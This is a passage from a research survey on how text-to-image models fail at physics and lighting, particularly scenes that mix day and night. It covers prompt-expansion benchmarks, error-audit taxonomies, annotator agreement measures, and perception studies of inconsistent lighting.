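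| PhyBench, optics (out of 3) | DALL·E 3 | 2.41 | 2.65 |
| Commonsense-T2I | DALL·E 3 | 34.0% | 48.9% |
| OmniPhys | Qwen-Image | 13.1% | 17.6% |
| OmniPhys | Wan2.6 | 21.2% | 27.2% |
| GenOlympiad, physical consistency (strict) | GPT-Image-2.5 | 8.1% | 25.0% |

How much prompt rewriting helped varied between tests. Meng and colleagues gave PhyBench's rewriter, GPT-4, an advantage by telling it which physical law applied. In GenOlympiad, the large gain came from rewriting by GPT-5.6 Sol, while PromptEnhancer, a specialised rewriting model, raised the same score only from 8.1 to 8.3. Even with GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict score for spatial reasoning fell from 18.4 to 12.5. In OmniPhys, Qwen-Image's and Wan2.6's own prompt expansion helped mainly with properties of objects, such as melting, and did little for optics.

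Xu and colleagues developed a method called OmniPrompt to improve the instructions given to the rewriter. It works in a loop:

1. GPT-4o expands a few prompts according to its current instructions.
2. The image model makes four pictures from each expanded prompt.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro checks the pictures against the statements and gives a short reason for each verdict.
4. GPT-4o looks for problems across the whole batch and revises the instructions.
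5. The program keeps the revision only if it improves the joint score on a separate set of prompts.

The loop revised the instructions using 37 prompts, without changing the image model. Checking several prompts at once makes GPT-4o less likely to add a rule because of one unlucky picture.

The next table compares joint scores on a version of the test with fewer diffraction prompts. "Simple expansion" means that GPT-4o used the starting instructions, which tell it to reason about the physics before describing the scene. TextGrad is an existing method that revises the instructions after each prompt instead of after a batch.

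| Image model | Original prompt | Simple expansion | TextGrad | OmniPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 11.0% | 20.5% | 20.9% | 22.1% |
| Janus-Pro 7B | 7.1% | 23.0% | 24.4% | 25.4% |
| Lumina-Image 2.0 | 10.2% | 20.0% | 18.9% | 21.4% |

OmniPrompt at least doubled every score, but most of the gain came from simple prompt expansion. The revised instructions added only 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points. They also worked with other image models. Instructions developed for Lumina-Image raised Seedream 4.0's score by 45.7% relative to its original level. Refraction and diffraction improved, but reflection remained difficult.

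Some of the extra gain may come from fitting the images to the grader, since Gemini supplied both the feedback during the loop and the final grades. More importantly, a higher score after prompt expansion doesn't mean the image model is any better at physics. GPT-4o inferred that the iron should sink, and the image model drew a sunken block because the new prompt described one. Expansion is still useful to someone who only wants a correct picture.

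Expanding the prompt could plausibly prevent some mixed day and night scenes. A language model could turn "a city street" into a description of a street at noon, with bright pavement and the lamps off. None of these researchers tested this, and a written description would help less with the exact direction of a shadow.

### What the tests suggest about causes

Expanding the prompts improved the results, which shows that part of the problem is inferring the outcome. DALL·E 3 could draw many of the outcomes in PhyBench when a prompt described them, but often failed when the prompt only implied them.

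Faulty inference can't explain every failure, however. DALL·E 3 normally uses a language model to expand prompts, and in several of the failures Fu, He and colleagues examined, the expanded prompt included the correct outcome but the image was still wrong. DALL·E 3 tended to fail on familiar objects in unusual states, such as unlit lightbulbs and completely melted ice cream.

Co-occurrence bias in the training images could explain this. If nearly every lightbulb in the training data is lit, the model may draw a lit one whatever the prompt implies. Meng and colleagues similarly suggest that models did well on their optics prompts because ordinary photographs contain optical effects, and badly on chemistry because the training data contain few of the scenes they tested. These explanations are conjectures, since neither group examined the training data.

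Captions may strengthen the associations. Because writers leave out usual details, the caption of an ordinary street photograph is unlikely to say that the pavement is sunlit or the lamps are off. A model trained on such captions would have few chances to connect the word "noon" with unlit lamps. This is also conjecture, because none of the prompt tests compared models trained on different captions.

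Fu, He and colleagues measured the similarity of the two prompts in each pair as represented by CLIP, a text encoder that many Stable Diffusion models use to read prompts. The models did worse on pairs with nearly identical representations. If "with electricity" and "without electricity" produce similar lists of numbers, the image network has little information to distinguish them. This is a correlation, and pairs with similar wording may be harder for other reasons.

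Stable Diffusion 3 also did better with negative prompts, which steer the picture away from a description. Its score rose from 21.7% to 37.7% when it received the opposite prompt from each pair as a negative prompt. The model could therefore draw more of the correct outcomes than it did by default, but the negative prompts contained a hint that an ordinary user wouldn't provide.

A prompt for a street lamp at noon poses much the same problem as one for a lightbulb without electricity, because the object is usually pictured lit but the prompt implies that it is off. A model might still show the lamp lit, with the usual pool of light on dark pavement, which would be impossible at noon.

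### Seasons and times of day

*TempViz* (Holtermann, Krebs and Lauscher, 2026) tested whether models can correctly depict how things change over time. Its 7,940 prompts cover landscapes, animals, buildings, maps and artworks. Typical prompts are for a photorealistic landscape in January, an alpaca that is one month old or a map of Europe in 1938. The prompt gives the time, and the model has to infer what should look different.

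Two people judged 500 pictures from five models. They answered separate questions about whether each picture was free of visual errors, showed the right subject and fitted the time. No model got the time right in more than 75% of pictures in any category, including landscapes. Historical maps were the hardest, with some models succeeding on only about 15% of them.

Models that made fewer visual errors weren't more accurate about time. FLUX.1 produced the highest share of pictures without visual errors (87%), but only 38% of its pictures fitted the time, compared with 46% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a much older model. With about 100 pictures per model, that eight-point difference could easily be due to chance, but the results give no sign that the newer model depicted time more accurately.

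The landscape prompts include times of day, such as morning, as well as seasons and dates, but Holtermann and colleagues combine all of these in one score. To help the judges, they listed words that a correct picture should match. The published list for landscapes covers the four seasons, with words such as "snowy" for winter, but has no entries for morning or night. The results therefore don't show how well models handle daylight and darkness.

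Automatic graders had trouble with the same pictures. CLIPScore, a common measure of how well a picture matches its prompt, had almost no correlation with the human judgements about time. The best grader was GPT-5, with a macro F1 of 72%, compared with about 48% for random guessing. Macro F1 averages a grader's performance on correct and incorrect pictures, so a grader can't score well by rejecting everything. GPT-5 made its fewest mistakes on maps, but its macro F1 there was only 48%. Nearly all the maps were wrong, and its scores imply that it recognised none of the few correct ones.

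Night scenes may be particularly hard to grade. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) examines models that change the conditions in an image, for example by turning day into night. Vision-language judges accepted 95.8% of the night scenes from the two best-rated models. But in a comparison of CLIP features, every model's night scenes were 65 to 110 times as far from the real ones as the baseline was, compared with 4 to 45 times for other conditions. The judges may have missed errors in light and colour, though a large distance between features doesn't prove that a scene is physically impossible. Küchler and colleagues also found such judges unreliable on fine details of lighting.

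A more demanding prompt about time of day comes from Niu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *WISE*, a test of world knowledge with 1,000 prompts. It asks for "The Statue of Liberty at 10 pm Dubai time". New York is eight or nine hours behind Dubai, so the picture should show early afternoon. GPT-4o grades consistency with the prompt ($C$), realism ($R$) and aesthetic quality ($A$) from 0 to 2, and the final score is

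$$\frac{0.7\,C + 0.2\,R + 0.1\,A}{2}$$

This formula could reward an impossible picture. The table shows how it would treat three attractive pictures of the statue, using hypothetical grades.

| Picture | $C$ | $R$ | $A$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary afternoon | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary night | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Afternoon sky over a dark, lamplit island | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.45 |

The impossible scene scores higher than the realistic night scene because half of it matches the requested time. If the judge looked only at the sky and gave full marks for consistency, the impossible scene would score 0.80. Niu and colleagues chose these weights to test knowledge, so a low realism grade has little effect on the total.

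Other researchers do give graders explicit descriptions of light. *VISTAR* covers the direction of light but states it in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to infer it. *AesRM* (2026), a paper on judging generated video, describes how daytime, night, dusk and dawn should look. The impossible street fits neither its daytime nor its night description. A daytime scene should be bright overall and gets a poor grade if it is dark for no reason, while an outdoor night scene should have large dark areas and no sunlight.

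*AesRM* also has a rule that anything visible through the window of a room at night must look like night too. Of these tests, this rule comes closest to checking that different parts of a picture show the same time of day. A similar rule for streets would require the pavement to match the sky.

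## Audits: how researchers classify the errors

A prompt test checks for one expected result, such as a block of iron lying at the bottom of a tank. In an audit, several people inspect a set of generated images and record each error using a fixed list of categories, so they can find mistakes that nobody had thought to test for.

*Qualitative Failures of Image Generation Models and Their Application in Detecting Deepfakes* (Borji, 2023) gives an early list of these errors. Borji collected pictures from Reddit, Twitter and other sites, left out those whose prompts deliberately called for something odd, and sorted the errors into five classes: body parts; geometry; physics; semantics and logic; and text, noise and details. The physics class covers shadows, reflections and floating objects. It also includes a rough check on the time of day, because the sun casts longer shadows in late afternoon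 than at midday. Borji discarded every picture without a visible fault, so the list can't be used to estimate how often these errors occur.

### Building an audit

Researchers first choose pictures that suit their question. For *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) wanted pictures of people that could pass for photographs. They generated more than 3,000 with Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion, and kept 450 that didn't look generated at first glance.

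Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) took a broader sample in *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts*. They gave captions of real photographs to 13 image generators and labelled about 3,000 of the resulting images. They discarded images that were low-quality or in an unrealistic style, but did not pick out the most convincing ones.

Researchers next draft the categories. Kamali and colleagues started with errors described in academic papers, media guides and online forums. They revised the draft while making the pictures and running an online experiment, in which visitors tried to tell the generated pictures from photographs and could explain their answers. Several team members noted recurring errors independently, then settled their differences by discussion.

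Wojciechowicz, Łubniewska and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, began without a list of error categories. They studied edited images, for which a user supplies a background, pictures of one or two products and an instruction, such as placing a leather sofa under the windows of a dining room. They described the errors in a first batch of results, then merged, split and redefined their categories over several trial rounds. They stopped when the same categories worked for clothing, furniture, cosmetics, electronics and cars. Researchers auditing street scenes in a similar way might merge "pavement too dark" and "sky too bright" into one category, because both describe the same mismatch.

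In *VIGIL*, two people labelled each picture independently and a third resolved their disagreements. Xiao and colleagues had three people annotate each picture in sequence. The first marked the errors, and the second and third each added any that had been missed. The researchers kept all the marks, even where the annotators had interpreted something differently. Three other people then rated a sample of the marks as 0 for no error, 0.5 for an ambiguous one or 1 for a clear one. Annotating in sequence should find more errors than one person working alone, but it can't show whether two people would have found the same errors independently.

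### Measuring agreement

If two people label the same pictures differently, the error count depends on who labeled them. The simplest check is the percentage of pictures they label the same way, but this can be misleading when an error is rare.

Suppose two people inspect 100 pictures. Each marks a physical error in 10 of them, but they choose the same picture only six times. They still agree on 92 pictures, because neither of them marked anything in the other 86. A measure called Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

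$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement between the two people, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned at random. α is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. In this example, it is only 0.56.

Positive specific agreement ignores the pictures that both people left unmarked:

$$\mathrm{PSA} = \frac{2m}{n_1+n_2}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of errors the two people recorded, and $m$ is the number they both recorded. The example gives 12 ÷ 20, or 0.60. The same labels can produce an agreement of 92%, 0.60 or 0.56, so the published figures in the next table are not directly comparable.

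| Study | What people labelled | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VIGIL* | Descriptions of errors in edited images | Positive specific agreement | 0.81 |
| *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) | Areas of a picture that look wrong | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.82 |
| *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) | Whether an object is shown appropriately | Simple agreement | 0.64 to 0.92 |

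The *VIGIL* figure partly depends on a language model. The annotators described the errors in their own words, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash decided which descriptions referred to the same error. When the researchers checked Gemini on 100 similar comparisons, its counts exactly matched a human expert's 92% of the time.

In *Skill-Aligned Annotation*, people agreed with each other more when they marked the faulty areas with a brush than when they rated the whole picture from 1 to 5. The confidence interval for the brushing result is wide, from 0.56 to 0.89.

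The study of cultural objects shows how wording can cause disagreement. Under one rule, a guide cane, used by blind people, "must have sections that are a white color". An annotator took this to mean at least two white sections, but the rule's writer would have accepted one. A rule such as "the lighting must be consistent" leaves even more room for interpretation. It would be clearer to ask whether the sky and the ground could have been lit at the same time of day.

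In Kamali and colleagues' study, four co-authors independently labelled 218 pictures, two others reviewed and edited each annotation, and another checked all the annotations for consistency. Their account of this process gives no figure for agreement between the labellers, so we can't tell how much the first labels differed.

### Where the mixed scene belongs

Kamali and colleagues sort errors into five categories. The table shows how many of the 218 pictures had each kind. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a picture can have several kinds of error.

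| Category | Example | Share of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A guitar with slack strings | 58.7% |
| Anatomical | A hand with an extra finger | 51.4% |
| Stylistic | Waxy skin | 39.0% |
| Violation of physics | Shadows pointing in different directions | 9.2% |
| Sociocultural | Swimsuits at a funeral | 5.5% |

A noon sky over a lamplit street fits best under violations of physics, but it could also fit the stylistic category, which includes pictures whose parts seem to come from different scenes.

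The group's earlier guide for the public, *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024), has the same overlap. It lists inconsistent shadows under physics, but its style category shows a runner who seems pasted onto the background, partly because the light on her doesn't match. The guide classifies the first error by its physical cause and the second by the impression it makes, though both involve light that doesn't fit the scene.

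*VIGIL* has five categories for edited images:

- changes to the appearance of an inserted object
- changes to the background
- objects in the wrong place and other failures to follow instructions
- physical and integration errors, such as wrong lighting, shadows, perspective or scale
- missing objects

Wojciechowicz and colleagues mention lighting in their definitions of both background errors and physical errors, although they describe the categories as non-overlapping. For example, a user might supply a photograph of a street at noon and ask for a lamp post, and the model might add a glowing lamp and darken the pavement around it. This is a background error because the pavement should have stayed as it was. It is also a physical and integration error because the light no longer fits the scene. One auditor could record both errors, while another might record only one.

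*Sora Detector* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists nine kinds of error that can appear in a single frame of generated video. One covers light, shadow and materials that contradict physical laws, and a scene that mixes day and night lighting fits most obviously there. But such a scene could also show signs of three other kinds: unnatural colour combinations, impossible combinations of objects and settings, and uneven image quality with traces of editing.

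*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) separates conflicts with the prompt from conflicts with knowledge about the world. It divides conflicts with the prompt into object, attribute and scene levels, based on how computer-vision tasks range from whole images to single pixels. For example, showing a pear instead of a peach is an object-level error, and showing a triangular clock instead of an oval one is an attribute-level error. Scene-level errors include a wrong setting or a wrong spatial relation between objects.

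The category of the mixed scene therefore depends on the prompt, which is another consequence of the competing definitions of hallucination. If the prompt is "a city street at noon", the dark pavement contradicts the requested time and could count as a scene-level error. If the prompt is "a city street", nothing in the picture contradicts it. The picture still breaks physical laws, however, and Chen and colleagues classify such violations, including a laser beam that fails to bend in glass, as domain-specific factual errors.

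| Scheme | Best fit for the mixed scene | Another possible category |
|---|---|---|
| Borji | Physics | Semantics and logic |
| Kamali and colleagues | Violation of physics | Stylistic inconsistency |
| *VIGIL* | Failed physical integration | Altered background |
| *Sora Detector* | Light, shadow and material | Colour, scene content or image quality |
| Chen and colleagues | Factual error about physical laws | Scene-level error, if the prompt gave a time of day |

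These placements are inferences from the definitions, because none of the schemes has a category for scenes that mix day and night.

### An audit record for the impossible street

Along with a label, *VIGIL* keeps a short written description for each category, which records details that a single label would leave out. In one record, an inserted armchair has become a rocking chair and a sofa isn't against the wall. The fields for background, physical errors and missing objects are empty.

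A record for a mixed day and night scene needs more detail, because the error is a mismatch between parts of the picture. The following example is imaginary.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prompt | "A city street" |
| Was the impossibility requested? | No sign of it; the prompt gives no time of day or artistic style |
| Sky | Bright blue, with sunlit clouds |
| Buildings | Dark walls and glowing windows |
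| Pavement | Dark except for yellow pools of light under the lamps |
| Road markings | White paint looks almost black outside the pools |
| Shadows | Point outward from the lamps; none point away from a sun |
| Innocent explanations considered | Dusk, deep shade, a solar eclipse, dark paving, blended exposures |
| Main category | Violation of physics |
| Secondary category | Stylistic inconsistency |
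| Severity | 3 out of 3 |
| Confidence | 0.83 |

The auditor can rule out dusk, deep shade and an eclipse as explanations, because none of them produces a bright midday sky over an open street lit only by lamps.

Dark paving is harder to rule out, since black asphalt can look dim even in daylight. The road markings help because white paint should look bright under a noon sky. If the paint is nearly black everywhere except under the lamps, too little light is reaching the ground.

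Blended exposures can't be ruled out, because a model might have learned to imitate composite photographs. The scene would still be impossible, but the picture could be a successful imitation of a real kind of image. The guide by Kamali and colleagues similarly warns that film stills and fashion photographs can look unnaturally perfect, and that a wide-angle lens can bend straight lines.

The severity scale in this example is also made up. A score of 1 means the error is visible only on close inspection, 2 means it affects one area, and 3 means it affects the whole scene. Severity and confidence need separate fields because the size of an error doesn't determine how certain reviewers are about it. The confidence score uses Xiao and colleagues' scale. Two reviewers gave the error a 1, and a third gave it 0.5 because of the possible composite, for an average of 0.83.

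Recording the request separately from the physical evidence also makes the record easier to correct. If the auditor later learns that the user wanted a street in the style of Magritte, they can keep the description of the sky and pavement and stop counting the picture as an unrequested error. Chu and colleagues check the prompts first and set aside any that conflict with physics or logic, because an impossible image made from such a prompt would reveal little about the model's limitations.

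The error is also harder to outline. Xiao and colleagues' annotators draw a boundary around each fault, which works well for a misshapen hand. In the mixed scene, the sky and the street each look normal on their own, so one annotator might outline the sky and another the pavement. Their outlines wouldn't overlap, and a program would record complete disagreement even though both people had noticed the same error. A better record would link the two regions and state why they conflict.

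### How common are lighting errors?

No published audit appears to count mixed day and night scenes. The nearest figures are for broader categories of physical error.

| Audit | Category | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamali and colleagues | Violation of physics | 20 | 9.2% of pictures |
| *VIGIL* | Physical and integration errors | 330 | 26.0% of pictures |
| Xiao and colleagues | Physics | 299 | 1.6% of marked errors |

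The figures measure different things. Xiao and colleagues' percentage looks small because it is a share of all 18,202 errors their annotators marked, including more than 10,000 distorted edges and shapes. If each of the 299 physical errors were in a different picture, about 10% of the pictures would have one, close to Kamali and colleagues' result. The true share is probably lower because some pictures may have had more than one.

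*VIGIL*'s figure is probably higher because inserting a sofa into an existing photograph requires the model to match the light already there, which leaves many chances for error. All of its images also came from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

Two other audits come closer to separating lighting from other physical errors or to covering a large number of images. *SynArtifact* (Cao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) labelled 1,310 images with 13 kinds of error and gave lighting its own group. *ArtifactLens* (2026), which reuses that data, lists two lighting labels, "luminance discrepancy" and "impractical luminosity". The first would fit the impossible street. Cao and colleagues found lighting errors infrequent compared with distorted, missing or duplicated parts, but note that the prompts, as well as the models, may have influenced this. Prompts about animals and single objects, for example,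 would produce few street scenes in which the lighting could be wrong.

Kang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *LEGION*, labelled 12,236 images and sorted the errors into three types: physics, distortion and structure. A vision-language model had already removed images with obvious signs of being generated. Such a filter might remove scenes that mix day and night.

Kamali and colleagues' selection could have had an even stronger effect. They left out pictures that looked generated at first glance, then labelled only those that viewers had identified correctly less than 80% of the time. Suppose 10% of a model's street scenes mix day and night, and researchers keep one in 50 of these but one in six of the others. Out of 3,000 pictures, they would keep six mixed scenes and 450 ordinary ones, so mixed scenes would make up 1.3% of the audit instead of 10%.

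The number of pictures matters too. If an error occurs at random with probability $p$, the chance of finding at least one in $n$ pictures is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If an error occurs once in 1,000 pictures, a random sample of 218 would have about a 20% chance of including one, and a sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance. An audit to measure how often mixed lighting occurs would therefore need thousands of outdoor scenes, chosen without regard to how realistic they look.

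Researchers could start by checking existing data for mixed lighting. Xiao and colleagues' labels include 299 physical errors and 297 colour errors, few enough to inspect by hand. This check could miss scenes that the original annotators overlooked or labelled differently, and the result would apply only to the prompts and generators in that study.

Automatic labelling would make larger audits cheaper, but it has worked poorly for physical errors. Xiao and colleagues asked several vision-language models whether each picture contained a given kind of error and scored the answers with F1, which rewards finding real errors without reporting false ones. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 91.7 out of 100 for faulty symbols such as garbled text but only 9.1 for physics, below the 12.0 expected from random guessing. In *VIGIL*'s stricter test, where a model had to describe the particular error, the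 best score for physical and integration errors was 0.15 out of 1.

Models trained to explain why a picture looks generated can also cite lighting errors without good reason. Xiao and colleagues found that two such models often gave vague explanations, such as "inconsistent light source", without tying them to anything visible in the picture. Counting these explanations would be an unreliable way to measure lighting errors.

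### From labels to causes

A picture that mixes day and night could result from a prompt that mentions both noon and street lamps, from weak links between distant parts of the image, or from composites in the training data. An auditor looking at the finished picture would label the error the same way in each case, so even an accurate count would not explain why the model made it.

Some schemes blur the distinction between a visible error and its cause. Kamali and colleagues attribute functional errors to a lack of understanding of how real objects work. Slack guitar strings are visible in the picture, but the picture alone can't confirm that a lack of understanding caused them. A model might also draw slack strings because fine lines are hard to render at low resolution.

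Comparing error rates between groups of pictures can help researchers find possible causes. In *VIGIL*, 51.1% of the cosmetics pictures had a physical or integration error, compared with 3.0% of the clothing pictures. Bottles may be harder to get right because they are shiny and cast new shadows on a table, while a person wearing new clothes often keeps much of the original lighting. But the prompts and backgrounds also differed, and the labels don't show how much each factor contributed.

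Error counts are also hard to compare between generators. Xiao and colleagues' annotators marked 38 physical errors in at most 200 pictures from FLUX.1 [dev], but only 18 in at most 400 from the much older Stable Diffusion 1.4. The newer model may be worse at physics, or its sharper pictures may make false shadows easier to see or show more scenes in which shadows matter.

To test a suspected cause, researchers could end an experiment with an audit. For example, they could generate several thousand images with each of two prompts, "a city street at noon" and "a city street at noon with glowing street lamps". Auditors who didn't know which prompt had produced each image would then count the scenes that mixed day and night lighting. If the second group had many more, the added words would be at least part of the cause.

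## Experiments on whether people notice

Auditors can record only the errors they see, and people often miss inconsistent lighting. Vision scientists discovered this before text-to-image models existed, using pictures of cubes, doctored photographs and composite street scenes. Most of their experiments changed only the direction of the light. A noon sky over a lamplit street also has conflicting brightness and colour, so its inconsistency may be easier to notice.

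### Cubes with the light on the wrong side

In early experiments, people looked at a group of identical objects, one of them lit from a different side, and found the odd one in about a tenth of a second. In *Perceiving Illumination Inconsistencies in Scenes* (2001 memo, 2005 journal article), Ostrovsky, Cavanagh and Sinha questioned whether these people were responding to the lighting. Identical objects under the same light look identical, so people could find the odd one by comparing patterns.

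They removed this shortcut by turning each cube to a random angle. In half of the displays, all the cubes were lit from the same direction, and in the other half, the light on one cube came at right angles to the light on the rest. When all the cubes faced the same way, people judged about 90% of the displays correctly after seeing them for 120 milliseconds. With the cubes at random angles, accuracy averaged at most 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

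Ostrovsky and colleagues also edited photographs so that the light on one part differed from the rest by about 90 degrees on average. People saw 23 pairs of scenes, one edited and one untouched, and had to pick the edited one. With one second per picture they did no better than chance, and with five seconds they chose correctly 70% of the time. The longer times always came later in the session, so practice may explain some of the gain. In a preliminary test, people who were given no hint about lighting stayed at chance even with five seconds.

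The researchers conclude that the visual system estimates the light's direction region by region and never checks that the estimates agree. They suggest that our ancestors had little need for such a check, because a single sun lights every region from the same direction. People inspecting generated images are therefore likely to miss the kind of fault Farid found in DALL·E 2, whose shadows he described as generally consistent locally but not globally.

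Painters have also benefited from people's failure to notice inconsistent lighting. Cavanagh (2005) gives the example of *The Birth of the Virgin*, a fifteenth-century painting by Fra Carnevale. The people in the foreground cast deep shadows but those on the plaza behind them cast none, and a brightly lit alcove has only a small door to let the light in. Cavanagh notes that these inconsistencies do not jar the viewer.

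### How large an error has to be

Lopez-Moreno, Sundstedt and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring the perception of light inconsistencies*, looked for the smallest lighting error that people can detect. They showed 55 people computer-generated pictures of eight abstract, rounded objects. The main light came from the same direction for seven of the objects and from a different direction for the eighth, which people had to pick out. They had no time limit and took about 15 seconds on average.

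When the directions of the two lights differed by 20 degrees or less, people did about as well as guessing, which would be right one time in eight. When both lights were in front of the objects, people needed a difference of more than 30 degrees to do better than guessing. Participants with an artistic background gave about 15% more correct answers.

The threshold in these experiments is the point where people start to beat guessing, which is well short of the point where most of them see the error. If a share $p$ of viewers see it and the rest guess among eight objects, the share of correct answers is

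$$h = p + \frac{1-p}{8}$$

A result of 30% correct would therefore mean that only 20% of viewers had seen anything wrong.

Inconsistent lighting was harder to notice in photographs, where the threshold rose to between 30 and 40 degrees. Sixty people each looked at three photographs of a group of toys and other objects, with one object lit from a direction 20, 30 or 40 degrees away from the rest. Lopez-Moreno and colleagues avoided strong shadows on the ground, so their results measure how well people read shading, without the extra clues that clear shadows give in a street scene.

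*The Perception of Lighting Inconsistencies in Composite Outdoor Scenes* (Tan, Lalonde and colleagues, 2015) found no fixed threshold for noticing inconsistent lighting on buildings. The researchers rendered pictures from a detailed computer model of Trinity College Dublin and nearby streets, then combined a building under one sun with surroundings under another. Fourteen people saw three pictures at a time, two consistent and one combined, and chose the least realistic.

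In some views people noticed the smallest sideways change in the sun's position, 30 degrees, while in others they missed the largest, 90 degrees. Changes in the sun's height were harder to notice. Whether people noticed a change depended a lot on which way the building's walls faced, presumably because a small shift can put a flat wall into shade, whereas the shading on a rounded object changes gradually. The range of 30 to 40 degrees is therefore a rule of thumb for rounded objects without ground shadows, and it can be too high or too low for a real street.

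Even so, viewers would probably miss many of the errors that Giroux and colleagues measured, since the better image models were typically off by only 11 to 16 degrees.

### Two times of day in one picture

Tan and colleagues' other experiment comes closer to the mixed day and night scene. They took frames from 15 outdoor webcams on clear days, at four times between early morning and late afternoon. They cut a large building out of one frame and pasted it into a frame taken by the same fixed camera at another time, so only the light differed. Five people judged 240 images each as real or fake, with ten seconds per image. They knew which building might have been pasted in.

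Averaged over all the combinations, viewers caught about 67% of the composites but also called about 28% of the untouched frames fake. A morning building against a late-afternoon background was the easiest to catch, at about 86%. Detection also depended heavily on the scene. When an early-afternoon building was placed in a late-afternoon frame, all five viewers noticed in one scene and none did in another.

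All of these frames show daylight. None of the studies here mixes noon with night, but several of their results suggest that people would notice that mix more often than a misplaced shadow.

Tan and colleagues compared the building's brightness in each composite with its brightness under the background's own light. People noticed the mismatch more often when the difference was larger, although the correlation was only 0.31. Results from the Dublin pictures also suggest that a dark object against a bright background may be the easiest mismatch to see, but Tan and colleagues say this needs more study. The impossible street has the same arrangement, with dark ground under a bright sky.

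Ostrovsky and colleagues mention separate tests, without giving figures, in which people quickly found an object whose light differed in intensity or colour, even when the angles were random. They also found that people spotted inconsistent light on a face in about 0.3 seconds but took nearly twice as long when the face was upside down. Familiarity seems to help, and most people know what a street looks like at noon, though not as well as they know faces.

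A viewer can notice the dark pavement and glowing lamps without concluding that anything is wrong, since they might take the picture for dusk or for an edited photograph. A direct test could reuse the webcam method to join a noon sky to the ground at noon, dusk and midnight. Researchers would mix in untouched photographs of dusk and ask viewers to describe anything odd before the researchers mention light. The dusk photographs would show how often people object to a real scene.

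### Fifty thousand visitors to a website

Kamali and colleagues' viewer experiment tested how people judge authenticity in general. Visitors to a public website saw one picture at a time, said whether it was real or generated, and then learned the answer. In 2024, 50,444 people gave 749,828 answers. The main phase used the 450 generated pictures of people described in the previous section and 149 real photographs, and drew 539,749 answers from 37,568 people.

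Kamali and colleagues left out any picture that more than 90% of people got right. People correctly identified 76% of the remaining generated pictures and 74% of the real ones. The image generators were those available in 2024, so these percentages do not describe newer models.

The kind of error made little difference. Among the 218 audited pictures, people identified 65.0% of those with anatomical errors, 64.9% of those with stylistic errors and 64.1% of those with functional errors, such as slack guitar strings. The real differences are probably larger, because many pictures had several kinds of error and the audit excluded all the pictures that people found easy.

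Only 20 of the 218 pictures violated physics, too few for Kamali and colleagues to report how accurately visitors judged them. The experiment therefore can't show whether a false shadow reveals that a picture is AI-generated more or less often than an extra finger does. Visitors could also explain their answers, and 15% of their 34,675 comments mentioned physics, while 61% mentioned anatomy. GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted the comments, and a visitor who commented on a suspicious shadow might have been wrong about it.

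People identified 72% of the generated pictures when they had one second to look, 77% with five seconds, 80% with ten and 82% with twenty. Accuracy on real photographs stopped improving after five seconds. Extra time helped people most with functional errors, where accuracy improved by 18% between one second and unlimited time, compared with 11% for anatomical and stylistic errors. Lighting errors might well follow the same pattern as functional ones, since a viewer has to compare distant parts of the picture to find them.

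The table shows accuracy by type of scene.

| Scene | Generated pictures identified | Real photographs identified |
|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 72.7% | 71.1% |
| One person, full body | 77.2% | 75.5% |
| Posed group | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| Candid group | 73.4% | 74.8% |

Kamali and colleagues conclude that more complex scenes are easier to identify. The averages only partly support this, because generated candid groups, the most complex scenes, were almost as hard as portraits. The clearest contrast is in the hardest tenth of pictures, which included 16% of portraits but only 3% of posed groups.

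Human selection had a larger effect. The researchers took 39 of the pictures they had chosen, generated at least 11 new ones from each prompt, and showed visitors all 482 without selecting the best. The original choices were harder to identify than 84% of the new pictures. People who publish generated images usually select them too, and will tend to discard only the images whose errors they notice.

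### Rooms, buildings and landscapes

*What you see is not what you get anymore* (Högemann, Betke and Thomas, 2025) used pictures without people, which makes its experiment more relevant to street scenes. In April 2025, 104 German-speaking adults each judged 25 real photographs and 25 generated pictures of landscapes, architecture and interiors. Five models each produced five of the generated pictures.

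People gave the right answer 63.7% of the time. They recognised about 68% of the generated pictures as generated, but only 59% of the real photographs as real. Of the image models, Kolors made pictures that people identified 86.7% of the time, compared with only 29.0% for FLUX.1 [dev]. With FLUX.1 [dev], the more confident people were, the less often they were right.

Five pictures are a small sample of any model's work, and the researchers chose which ones to use. Participants also tended to find the same pictures hard, so the 5,200 answers contain about as much information as 197 independent ones. After the researchers allowed for this, pictures from FLUX.1 [dev] were still reliably harder to detect than those from three of the other four models.

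Participants could explain why they thought a picture was generated. Högemann and colleagues analysed 511 of these explanations and found 576 separate reasons.

| Kind of reason | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Style, such as texture, colour or blur | 190 |
| Semantics and logic, such as odd plants or furniture | 178 |
| Physics | 82 |
| Geometry | 78 |
| Intuition | 48 |

Light and shadow account for 59 of the 82 mentions of physics, or about a tenth of all the reasons. One participant wrote that the shadow angles "do not match at all". With FLUX.1 [dev], people more often complained that a picture looked too perfect or made them uneasy.

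These counts cover only what people said, and a viewer may have sensed that the light was wrong without being able to say so. Högemann and colleagues analysed only comments on generated pictures, so the table also leaves out any cases where participants rejected real photographs because the shadows looked wrong.

### When labellers and raters miss the error

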